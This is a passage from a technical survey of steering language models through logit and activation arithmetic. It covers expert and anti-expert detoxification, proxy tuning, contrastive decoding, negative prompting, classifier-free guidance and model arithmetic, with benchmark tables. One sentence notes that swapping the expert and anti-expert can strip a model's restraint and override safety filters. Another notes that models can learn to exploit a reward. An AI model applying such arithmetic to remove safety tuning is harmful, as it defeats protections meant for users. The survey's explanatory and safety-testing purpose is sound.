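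2. Fine-tune one model on each set. They tried GPT-2 in three sizes, with 124, 355 and 774 million weights. Tuning the anti-expert took between 18 minutes and 1 hour 37 minutes on one graphics processor.
3. At each token, run the base model, the expert and the anti-expert on the text so far. Keep only the base model's likeliest tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%.
4. Add α times the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's logits to the base logits of the remaining tokens, and draw one as usual. They set α to 2 after comparing the effects on toxicity and fluency.

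Both tuned models learn to write like people in a comment section. Subtracting one model's predictions from the other's cancels much of that style and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity. This is why the expert learns from harmless comments rather than harmless text in general.

For the test, each method wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored them for toxicity. The comparison included three earlier methods. PPLM adjusts the model's activations as it writes, using feedback from a toxicity classifier. It was so slow that it ran on only 1,000 prompts. GeDi uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each possible next token is to make the text toxic. The third method trains the base model further on the least toxic 2% of a large collection of web pages.

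| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) | Diversity (distinct three-token sequences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on clean text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Base model and anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
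| Expert and anti-expert, small | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| Expert and anti-expert, large | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert and anti-expert pair cut toxicity by about three quarters, with some loss of fluency and almost no loss of diversity. The small pair removed as much toxicity as the large one, so the extra size mainly improved fluency. The large pair was also slower, taking 0.33 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.19 for the small pair and 0.09 for GPT-2 alone.

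Human raters saw a smaller difference. They compared single continuations of 120 prompts and judged the steered model less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, with equal fluency. Part of the gap arises because the automatic measure checks whether any of 25 continuations is toxic, while most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless. Liu and colleagues also note that toxicity classifiers like the one used here overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities, so a model could improve its score partly by avoiding those mentions.

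### Subtraction without an expert

Toxic examples are often the only ones a developer has. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the anti-expert alone, with the base model standing in for the expert. The formula becomes

softmax( (1 + α)z − αz⁻ )

or 3z − 2z⁻ at α = 2. This beat every earlier method on toxicity, but perplexity doubled and diversity fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues blame the weaker contrast. The base model and the anti-expert differ in much more than toxicity, because one learned from web pages and the other from comments, and the formula subtracts all of it. Tripling the base logits may also reduce diversity, since it cubes the base model's probabilities wherever the anti-expert has no strong preference.

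The anti-expert alone did much worse at changing sentiment. Liu and colleagues tuned one model on about 5,000 positive film reviews and another on about 4,700 negative ones. With neutral prompts, the pair produced positive text 94% of the time, compared with 61% for the negative anti-expert alone and 50% for GPT-2. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 attempts, the pair produced positive text 36% of the time and the anti-expert alone 4%. The pair's larger coefficient, 3.2 against 2, accounts for some of the difference. But text can also move away from negative sentiment by becoming neutral or changing the subject. Subtracting dishonesty could likewise produce a model that says little, if the sum includes no honest expert.

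Using the positive expert alone had the opposite problem. It gave positive continuations to 44% of the negative prompts, more than the pair did, but perplexity more than doubled and the text kept drifting toward the subject of films.

### Tuning a large model through a small one

In the detoxification tests the small pair steered a base model six times its size. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took this much further. Their method, proxy tuning, computes

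z(large) + z(small, tuned) − z(small, untuned)

This is the 2021 rule with α = 1, except that the anti-expert is the small model before tuning and doesn't represent a bad trait. The difference contains whatever the tuning changed. If that change encodes a reward, as in the identity above, the sum approximates the large model trained on the same reward.

The researchers applied it to Meta's Llama 2 models. They steered the untuned 13B and 70B versions (13 and 70 billion weights) with the 7B Chat model minus the untuned 7B model, and compared the results with Meta's own Chat versions of the larger models. Averaged over five measures, proxy tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and Chat models at 13B and 88% at 70B. The 70B scores were:

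| Test | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| School math problems, correct | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice, correct | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| Misleading questions, written answers, true and informative | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

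Instruction-following and harmlessness transferred almost completely, but only about half of the improvement in mathematics did. The proxy-tuned model's written answers were true 92% of the time, compared with 86% for the directly tuned model, and were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights unchanged may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

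In written answers, the method most increased the probability of words in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In math solutions, it changed probabilities more than twice as much on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, as on the right side, where it fills in the result. This fits the view that instruction tuning mostly changes style and reasoning, and adds little knowledge. If so, a small proxy may be able to supply many of the traits that developers call values.

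Programming was a harder case. A 7B model that Meta had specialised for Python solved 68.9% of one set of problems within ten attempts. Using it as the expert raised the untuned 13B model's score from 33.7% to 65.7%, still below the 7B model's own score. With the same expert, the 70B model reached 70.7%, far short of the 89.2% that direct training achieved. Extra size seems to help less when the larger model has only general training and the small model is already a specialist.

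### How a junk token wins

The rule's characteristic failure comes from dividing by very small probabilities. Suppose a junk token, such as a scrap of computer code in the middle of a sentence, has a probability of 0.001 under both the base model and the expert, and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. The expert's probability is 100 times the anti-expert's. At α = 2, the formula squares that ratio and multiplies the token's weight by 10,000, from 0.001 to 10. If the expert and anti-expert agree about every other token, the others keep a combined weight of 0.999, so the software picks the junk token 91% of the time.

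The anti-expert's low estimate has nothing to do with toxicity. Training does little to make such small probabilities accurate, because the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 hardly affects a model's average performance. But that difference matters a great deal in the formula. If the anti-expert had given the token a probability of 0.0001, the token's final probability would have been 9%. Subtraction makes this possible because dividing by the anti-expert's probability can raise a token's weight without limit, while multiplying by an expert's probability can never raise it, since probabilities don't exceed 1.

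*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a real example. The method subtracts the log-probabilities of a small general-purpose model, the "amateur", from those of a large one, on the grounds that faults such as repetition are worse in small models. In a passage where "1961" was a correct next word, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the amateur gave it 8 in 100 trillion. The ratio between the two, nearly 40,000, was the highest of any token, so the subtraction ranked "NetMessage" first.

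Their remedy is a plausibility cutoff. Before subtracting, the software discards every token that the large model rates less than a tenth as probable as its top token. In the code example, if the top token has a probability of 0.6, the threshold is 0.06 and the junk token is discarded. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) writes the rule in logits, keeping a token if its logit is within log 10 (about 2.3) of the highest. Each remaining token gets the score (1 + β)z − βz⁻, where β sets the strength of the subtraction. This is the 2021 anti-expert-only formula with a cutoff added.

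The cutoff also corrects the opposite error, in which subtraction penalises an obviously right token because the amateur predicts it too. After the fragment "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave the ending that completes "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99. The difference in log-probability was therefore close to zero, lower than for some bad continuations. But when the large model gives one token a probability that high, no other token reaches a tenth of it, so the cutoff leaves only the right ending. With the cutoff, human raters judged text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from nucleus sampling, a standard way of drawing tokens, 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

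The third step of the 2021 procedure is a looser version of the same protection. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%, which can let in hundreds of unlikely tokens when the base model is unsure. A cutoff relative to the top token's probability is stricter in those cases.

Either version also limits steering, because a token whose probability under the base model falls below the cutoff can never appear, however probable it is under the expert. Proxy tuning sometimes depends on such tokens. When Liu and colleagues steered large models with a small expert tuned on math problems, the large models put their final answers after four hash marks more than 99.7% of the time, a format that only the expert had learned. In another example, the untuned 13B model continued a list of hateful statements, while the proxy-tuned version refused. A strict cutoff would have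 blocked that refusal if its first word had been less than a tenth as likely as another list item. A developer has to choose a cutoff low enough for the intended value to change the output and high enough to exclude junk.

### Several experts at once

The same arithmetic can combine more than two tuned models. Shi and colleagues developed multi-objective decoding, which at each step picks the token with the highest weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities. They tested it on three open models from the Tülu family. One had 7 billion weights and was specialised for code. The other two had 13 billion each, one tuned for safety and the other on general feedback about quality.

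| Weights (code, safety, quality) | Coding | Math | General reasoning | Toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Quality model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

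With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination was better than the code model on everything, including code, and almost eliminated its toxicity, but both 13B models were better at math. The equal weighting had the best reasoning score in the table and the worst coding score, below even the two models not specialised for code, so a weighted sum of predictions does not produce a weighted average of abilities. The researchers tried only these three weightings, which they say they set without careful selection, so the results don't show how smoothly performance varies between them.

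Another experiment is closer to the theory because all the models started from the same reference. Shi and colleagues trained copies of a 7B Llama 2 model separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At equal weights, multi-objective decoding earned 12.8% more total reward than averaging the three models' weights into a single model, which takes less compute. Training a new model on the combined reward did better at balancing harmlessness with humour, but each new balance needs its own training run. Reward models did all the scoring, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher reward alone doesn't prove the text is better, because models can learn to exploit a reward.

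### Vocabulary, cost and access

A developer can add two lists of logits only if each position stands for the same token in both. Models from different companies usually divide text into tokens differently, so for years the method worked only with models that shared a vocabulary, such as those from one family. Two recent approaches relax this requirement. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, match each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other, a mapping they compute once in advance. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts each model's predictions into predictions of single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Because all models share the same bytes and the conversion preserves each model's distribution over text, one pair of small models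 can in principle steer any number of large ones.

The amount of extra computation depends on the relative sizes of the models. A model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, and each helper model with n weights adds about 2n. Steering a 70B model with two 7B models therefore takes 20% more computation than running the 70B model alone, while combining three models of equal size triples the computation. All the models also have to fit in memory. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing some tuned models as small sets of changes to a shared base.

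Limited access to a model's predictions is the hardest limit for an outsider to overcome. With only the top 100 tokens from GPT-3, Liu and colleagues could still cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 52% to 11%. By the time of the proxy-tuning experiments, the interface to GPT-3.5 returned only the top five tokens and couldn't continue a partly written reply. The researchers could therefore steer only one token, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news. A small model with updated knowledge, which scored 37% by itself, raised GPT-3.5's score from 54.2% to 56.5%.

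### Uses since 2025

Current work mostly applies the formula to problems other than toxicity. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use it to make a model behave as if it hadn't been trained on certain material. Financial researchers want to test a model's forecasts on past events, but the model's training data often includes how those events turned out. Their method, divergence decoding, tunes one small model on the material to forget and another on material to retain. It then subtracts the "forget" logits from the "retain" logits, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the large model's logits.

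In one test, Merchant and Levy started with 294 large company mergers and selected 41 that Google's Gemma 3 27B could recall reliably and the 4B version mostly couldn't, since a small model that could already recall a deal would learn less from tuning. They then asked the steered 27B model to suggest acquisitions as if it were the end of the year before the deal. It named the real targets significantly less often. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only slightly, from 77.9% to 77.6%.

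They also tried banning the tokens that the "forget" model favours most strongly relative to the "retain" model. Banning can't multiply a junk token's weight by thousands. It worked better than the linear formula against word-for-word repetition of memorised text, but worse on questions about content. Banning 250 tokens at each step lowered the knowledge score further, to 75.1%. For verbatim text, simple counts of which token follows each pair of tokens worked well as helpers in place of neural networks, and took almost no compute to run.

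This method leaves the knowledge in the large model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the helpers can recover it. Small differences in format can also distort the subtraction. If one small model predicts a company's name after "1." and the other predicts its stock symbol, the difference between their logits reflects this mismatch as well as the knowledge to forget. Merchant and Levy reduced this formatting problem by tuning both helpers on questions and answers that the large model had written.

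Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that an ability is much harder to transfer than a style. They took the predictions of a 1.5B model trained to reason at length, subtracted those of the same model without that training, and used the difference to steer a 32B model that also lacked it. The 32B model's average score on six tests of mathematics, science and coding rose by 21.5% in relative terms. On one mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 22.5%, but a model of the same size trained directly on reasoning reached 45.8%. Across the six tests, the method closed 30% of the gap to that model, well below the 88% that proxy tuning achieved for Llama 2 70B. The small model can prompt the large one to write "Wait" and check its work, but how well the large model checks depends largely on what it can already do.

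Developers can also use the formula to inspect a model before releasing it. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, does this with *model diff amplification*, which takes the logits after a round of training and adds α times the change that training caused. This makes rare side effects easier to find. For example, if training raised the probability of a harmful opening word from one in a million to one in 10,000, a tester might never see it. With α = 1, the word's amplified weight is about one in 100. Attackers can use the same arithmetic to remove a model's restraint by swapping the expert and anti-expert. Zhang and colleagues list overriding safety filters among the published uses of logit arithmetic.

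Newer methods also adjust the sum as the model writes. *DLLG* (2026) learns how much to use each expert at every token, though it still requires the experts to share a vocabulary. Its training data shows only which experts answered each question correctly. *Merge and Guide* (2025) combines averaging model weights with guiding predictions, and describes multi-objective decoding as the closest earlier work.

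A recent retest is weak evidence about the original rule because it may have been run without steering. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) compared the rule with other methods on the same prompts, using three classifiers to judge sentiment. The rule came last, producing the intended sentiment 50.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% for GeDi. But the paper's appendix lists the rule's α as 0, which removes the expert and anti-expert from the formula. An unsteered model would also score about 50% if half the requests were for positive text and half for negative.

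## Subtracting a prompt: negative prompting

A developer can often get an anti-expert without tuning one, by prompting a pretrained model to write in an unwanted way. For each token, the software runs the same model twice, once on the normal prompt and the text so far, and once on that same input with an extra sentence in front, such as "The following text contains a threat". Tokens that become more likely with the extra sentence are probably related to threats, so the software lowers their probabilities before it draws the next token. It then appends that token to both inputs and repeats.

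*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) proposed an early version. It computes Δ for each token, which is the token's normal probability minus its probability after the extra sentence. If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the token's weight by exp(λΔ), where λ sets the strength; otherwise it leaves the weight alone. The multiplier never exceeds 1, so a junk token can't get the huge boost that dividing by a tiny probability can give it. But the rule is weak on rare words. If the extra sentence raises a slur's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, Δ is only −0.009, and even a λ of 100 leaves the slur 41% of its weight, whereas dividing by the tenfold increase would leave it 10%.

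They tested the method on GPT-2 XL with 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic text from language models. Averaged over six traits, including threats and profanity, the share of continuations that showed the trait fell from 39.4% to 28.8% at λ = 10 and 17.6% at λ = 100. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at λ = 10 and 21.4 at λ = 100. Human raters saw fewer bad continuations than the classifier did, but in their ratings λ = 100 also roughly halved the share, from 25.2% to 12.7%. To subtract several traits at once, the method gives each word the lowest Δ from any of the traits' prompts, so overlapping descriptions such as "toxicity" and "severe toxicity" don't penalise a word twice, as they would if the Δs were added.

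A model can serve as its own anti-expert only if it can detect the trait. Schick and colleagues tested for this ability by showing models a text and asking whether it contained each of the six traits. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT-2 XL was right 72.7% of the time, and the largest model tested, with 11 billion weights, was right 87.3% of the time.

### Instructions that name what they forbid

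Writing "do not produce threats" in the prompt would be simpler and need only one run. Schick and colleagues objected that models often misread negation, and that even a careful reader who sees "The following text is not racist" would expect the text to have something to do with racism, and would be surprised to read "the sun is shining".

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, compared the two approaches on Meta's OPT-6.7B. They wrote one sentence saying that the following text is offensive and a minimally changed version saying that it is not. They put the negated sentence in the prompt as an instruction and used the original for subtraction. They did the same for gender stereotypes, measuring bias as how far the model's probability of using a female pronoun for an occupation was from 0.5.

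| Method | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, most toxic prompts | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.152 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| Negated instruction | 0.200 | 0.441 | 0.254 |
| Trained classifier | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.201 |
| Subtracted prompt | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.157 |

Subtraction improved the results, while the negated instruction made them worse. On the most toxic prompts, human raters judged 43.8% of the steered continuations toxic, compared with 56.0% of those generated without control, though they found slightly fewer of the steered ones fluent. But OPT-6.7B had not been trained to follow instructions, so it treated the negated sentence as the start of a document, as Schick and colleagues describe.

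Chat models obey such instructions more often, but far from always. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, 2,500 questions with one natural single-word answer and told it not to use that word. The forbidden word still appeared in 5% of samples when the model had originally given it a probability below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or more. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts that failed and 13% of those that succeeded. So naming a word can make it more likely, but in most failures the instruction lowered the probability too little. For the most expected words, it cut the probability by 0.90 on average when it worked and by 0.19 when it didn't. The test is hard because a one-word answer leaves the model few alternatives.

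*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect in nine open models. After "do not mention X", X became more likely than in the baseline, especially when related text followed the instruction. One of the larger models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no increase. The baseline was the probability of X after a long stretch of intervening text, when the instruction had mostly worn off. Any word that has just appeared in a prompt tends to be more likely, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of "do not" from the effect of mentioning X.

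Avoiding the word doesn't remove the idea either. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in a model's activations. When the model was told to avoid the concept and complied, the classifiers could still detect it much more easily than when the prompt didn't mention it, though generally not more easily than when the model was told to write about it. The text also stayed closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. For example, a model told to describe a kitchen without knives might still write about chopping boards.

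Negation is still a weak point for language models. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were nearly perfect on affirmative prompts and significantly worse on negated ones, even though the negation shifted their logits in a consistent direction. According to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were no better at negation than smaller ones, or were worse, and that only instruction tuning eased the problem.

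Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, whether people in moral dilemmas "should" or "should not" take some action. The four smallest models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time when the question used "should" and 77% when it used "should not". Commercial models were generally more consistent, and turning on reasoning reduced one model's instability by 57%. However, the study tested judgements, and a model whose judgements change with the wording may still obey a prohibition.

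A plain instruction is a reasonable first attempt with a capable chat model. Subtraction has an adjustable strength, and it keeps the description of the unwanted trait out of the prompt that produces the starting predictions.

### From image generators to chatbots

The same subtraction developed separately in image generation. Early systems steered a diffusion model with a second network, a classifier that judged whether the half-finished image matched a label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained one model to predict both with and without a description, and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. As in the Bayesian reading above, that difference reflects how well the description fits the image, so the model supplies its own classifier. With γ for the strength, the formula is

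guided = unprompted + γ(prompted − unprompted)

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary prompted model. Higher values follow the prompt more closely at the cost of variety.

According to *VSF* (2025), a paper on image guidance, users later found that they could replace the empty prompt with a description of what they didn't want. The formula then starts from the unwanted prediction and moves away from it, toward the wanted one. These negative prompts typically list faults such as "bad anatomy" or "low resolution".

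Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied the formula to the logits of language models, which need no special training for it because they can continue a text with or without its prompt. In probabilities, the rule is

P(token | wanted prompt)^γ / P(token | unwanted prompt)^(γ−1)

With an empty negative prompt and γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, scored 77.9%. But answers to trivia questions got worse at all four sizes of LLaMA. Since guidance doubles the computation, Sanchez and colleagues also compared it with running a model twice as large. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, while guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on two.

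Their chatbot experiment used a real negative prompt. GPT4All, a small open chatbot, has a default instruction asking for "an appropriate response". The researchers changed this to ask for, say, a sad response, and subtracted the predictions under the default. The two instructions differed only in the style they asked for, so the subtraction cancelled nearly everything else. People compared the guided responses with responses to the edited instruction alone. The guided responses did best at γ = 3, where they followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons and were just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance fell from γ = 4 upward. The 611 votes covered six strengths, so the 75% figure is based on only about a hundred votes.

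In image generators, a negative prompt takes effect later than the normal prompt. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked which part of the picture each word affected as Stable Diffusion removed noise in 30 steps. In one example, the effect of "glasses" in the normal prompt was focused on a woman's face within the first four steps, while the effect of "glasses" in the negative prompt wasn't focused there until the eighth. The two predictions interact only when one is subtracted from the other, so the negative prompt has nothing to cancel until the normal prompt has begun to produce the object. Across their examples, the influence of negative nouns peaked around step 5 and that of negative adjectives levelled off around step 10. Negative prompts that started after step 11 could not remove an object.

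Starting a negative prompt too early can even create the object it names. When Ban and colleagues applied the negative prompt "glasses" for the first three steps and then dropped it, glasses appeared in a picture that had none without the negative prompt. They explain that subtracting an object's shape from a plain background leaves a pattern of that shape, which later steps fill in. Restricting the negative prompt to steps 5 to 15 removed objects about 85% as often as applying it throughout, and kept more of the original picture in about 83% of comparisons. A language model can't cancel a trait late in this way because it doesn't revise a token once it has drawn it, so the subtraction has to act at or before the word where the trait would appear.

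*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) uses guidance to make language models follow developers' standing instructions, and combines it with the plausibility cutoff from contrastive decoding. In an example from *Less is More* (2025), the prompt requests a short description of a dragon and the negative prompt is "Describe its flying ability". The negative prompt removed the phrase "capable of flight" from the answer, but the answer still mentioned the dragon's wings. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few developers use guidance when they run language models, and moves the formula into reinforcement learning instead. One attraction is that the extra run is then needed only during training, not for every user request.

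### Model arithmetic

Papers on negative prompting write the same formula with different coefficients. Pei and colleagues take the difference that the extra sentence makes and multiply it by α, which is negative for subtraction. Dekoninck and colleagues write M − cM_toxic, where M is the model with its normal prompt and M_toxic is the same model prompted to be toxic.

| Resulting formula | Guidance, γ | Pei and colleagues, α | Dekoninck and colleagues |
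|---|---|---|---|
| M² / M_toxic | 2 | −1 | M − 0.5 M_toxic |
| M^2.5 / M_toxic^1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | M − 0.6 M_toxic |
| M³ / M_toxic² | 3 | −2 | M − 0.67 M_toxic |
| M²⁵ / M_toxic²⁴ | 25 | −24 | M − 0.96 M_toxic |

The last column looks so different because Dekoninck and colleagues divide by the sum of the coefficients, which follows from their definition of the problem. Given distributions Q₁ to Qₙ with coefficients λ₁ to λₙ, they look for the next-token distribution P that minimises

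λ₁ KL(P‖Q₁) + … + λₙ KL(P‖Qₙ)

Write Λ for the sum of the coefficients. Expanding each divergence and collecting the terms in log P turns the expression into

Λ · KL(P‖P\*) + a constant, with P\* ∝ Q₁^(λ₁/Λ) × … × Qₙ^(λₙ/Λ)

If Λ is positive, the minimum is at P = P\*, so each coefficient is divided by Λ. If Λ is negative, minimising the expression means moving P as far from P\* as possible, which has no useful solution. If Λ is zero, as in M − M_toxic, all the probability goes to the token with the highest ratio of M to M_toxic, which is often a junk token. Small changes in c therefore have very large effects as c approaches 1.

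Suppose a model has written "You are such a" and only three words can follow:

| | friend | genius | idiot |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| M_toxic | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| M^2.5 / M_toxic^1.5 | 1.076 | 1.559 | 0.038 |
| M − 0.6 M_toxic (the row above, rescaled) | 0.402 | 0.583 | 0.014 |
| M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.000 |

Plain subtraction cuts the probability of "idiot" from 20% to 1.4%. It also makes "genius" more likely than "friend" because the toxic prompt happened to make "genius" especially rare, even though neither word is an insult. At c = 0.96, it would choose "genius" more than 99.99% of the time.

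The union operator avoids this side effect. It gives each token the higher of its two log-probabilities, so a token scores highly if either prompt makes it likely. Dekoninck and colleagues derive it from the same minimisation by letting the weights vary from token to token, so that each token counts only toward the distribution that gives it the higher probability. With a positive weight, the union can blend traits that a sum can't. When asked what a UFO is, a model prompted to be both an alien and a human answered only as an alien. Summing separate alien and human prompts made it answer mostly as a human, while their union mixed the two.

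Subtracting the union lowers the weight only of tokens that the toxic prompt makes more likely. For every other token, the union equals M, and (1 − 0.96)/0.04 leaves exactly one copy of M, so "friend" and "genius" keep their ratio of 5 to 3. The affected tokens get the weight M × (M/M_toxic)²⁴, which reduces "idiot" to less than one in a trillion, close to a ban. Even a token that the toxic prompt makes only 10% more likely loses about nine tenths of its weight. Because both distributions sum to 1, the toxic prompt must make some token more likely wherever the two differ, so the formula also suppresses words at positions where no toxic word was likely.

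For their main test, Dekoninck and colleagues took 2,000 toxic messages from /pol/, a forum on 4chan, and had three models write replies of up to 32 tokens. They measured each reply's toxicity with Perspective API and its perplexity with the unsteered model. In the table, C is a trained toxicity classifier, and each cell gives toxicity, then perplexity.

| Formula | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
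|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.288, 13.5 | 0.264, 22.9 | 0.269, 19.8 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 0.251, 15.5 | 0.230, 27.7 | 0.253, 22.5 |
| M + C | 0.234, 14.7 | 0.212, 24.4 | 0.241, 20.6 |
| M − 0.6 M_toxic | 0.208, 12.7 | 0.183, 32.4 | 0.190, 23.1 |
| M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) | 0.201, 11.1 | 0.170, 22.9 | 0.193, 19.7 |
| M − 0.96 union(M_toxic, M) + 0.04 C | 0.172, 11.4 | 0.148, 23.9 | 0.174, 20.3 |
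| M − 0.99 union(M_toxic, M) + 0.01 C | 0.162, 12.9 | 0.150, 28.0 | 0.174, 24.8 |

The union removed little more toxicity than plain subtraction, and slightly less on MPT-7b. Its advantage was fluency, since perplexity stayed at or below the unsteered level on all three models. Low perplexity is only a rough guide to fluency, because text that keeps to the model's most likely words also scores well. Adding the classifier helped more. The division turns its coefficient of 0.04 or 0.01 into 1 in both formulas, the same as in M + C.

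GPT-4 judged the replies for harmlessness and relevance. On Llama-2-13b, it preferred the union 40% of the time and plain subtraction 38% of the time, and called the rest draws. The union led by 8 or 9 percentage points on the other two models. Adding the classifier widened the lead on Llama-2-13b to 8 points.

Both methods depend on how well the model follows the toxic prompt. On the smallest GPT-2, plain subtraction with c = 0.5 lowered toxicity only from 0.30 to 0.28, and the classifier lowered it to 0.27. On GPT-2 Large, plain subtraction lowered toxicity from 0.29 to 0.24, and the union with c = 0.9 lowered it to 0.21.

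Prompts can also serve as both the expert and the anti-expert. Dekoninck and colleagues gave Llama-2-13b the openings of negative film reviews and tried to make it finish them positively. A prompt for positive sentiment raised the average sentiment score from 0.20 to 0.26. Subtracting 0.6 times the predictions under a negative prompt raised the score further, to 0.40, while perplexity rose only slightly, from 12.4 to 12.9.

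They then tested how predictably a coefficient controls a trait. They combined several prompts and a classifier in two long formulas, varied one coefficient at a time and measured the trait in answers to 1,000 requests. Happiness, simplicity, formality and educational content all rose roughly in a straight line with the coefficient's share of the total. Talk of sport, however, barely increased until its relative strength passed 1. At that point the formula began to subtract the ordinary helpful prompt, and talk of sport then rose above the level that asking for it in the prompt had produced. Perplexity never exceeded 6.2 in these tests, compared with 4.8 for the least fluent of the individual prompts.

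## Adding directions to a model's activations

Negative prompting needs a second run of the model for every token. A steering vector comes from a similar subtraction inside the network, which the developer carries out once, in advance:

1. Write pairs of examples that differ in the trait and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on each example and record its activations at one layer.
3. In each pair, subtract the activation without the trait from the one with it, then average the differences.
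4. While the model generates text, add this average, times a coefficient, to its activations at that layer.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Suppose a model's had only two, the first tracking how flattering an answer is and the second how long it is, and a developer recorded four pairs:

| Pair | Flattering answer | Candid answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
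| 2 | (5, 4) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 6) | (1, 5) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (6, 3) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Average | (4, 3.5) | (2, 3) | (2, 0.5) |

The steering vector is (2, 0.5). If the model later produces an activation of (5, 3), a coefficient of −1 changes it to (3, 2.5), and a coefficient of −2 changes it to (1, 2). Length varied from 1 to 6 across the examples, and subtracting within pairs cancelled most of that variation. The remaining 0.5 means steering away from flattery also shortens answers a little. More pairs would shrink this remainder if it arose by chance, but not if flattering answers tend to be longer.

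The method shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can also shift some too far. An activation of (1, 3) is already candid, and a coefficient of −1 moves it to (−1, 2.5), outside the range of the examples. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation, because the resulting behaviour depends on both the coefficient and how much of the trait was already present.

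### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts, which could be as short as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on both, subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15, and added the result to the activations near the start of the user's prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

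The method can capture more than individual words. Both "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" mention weddings, yet adding the difference between their activations made the model talk about weddings. In a test on GPT-2 XL with the simpler pair "weddings" and a blank, steering at the best layer, the sixth of 48, raised the share of completions containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to over 90%.

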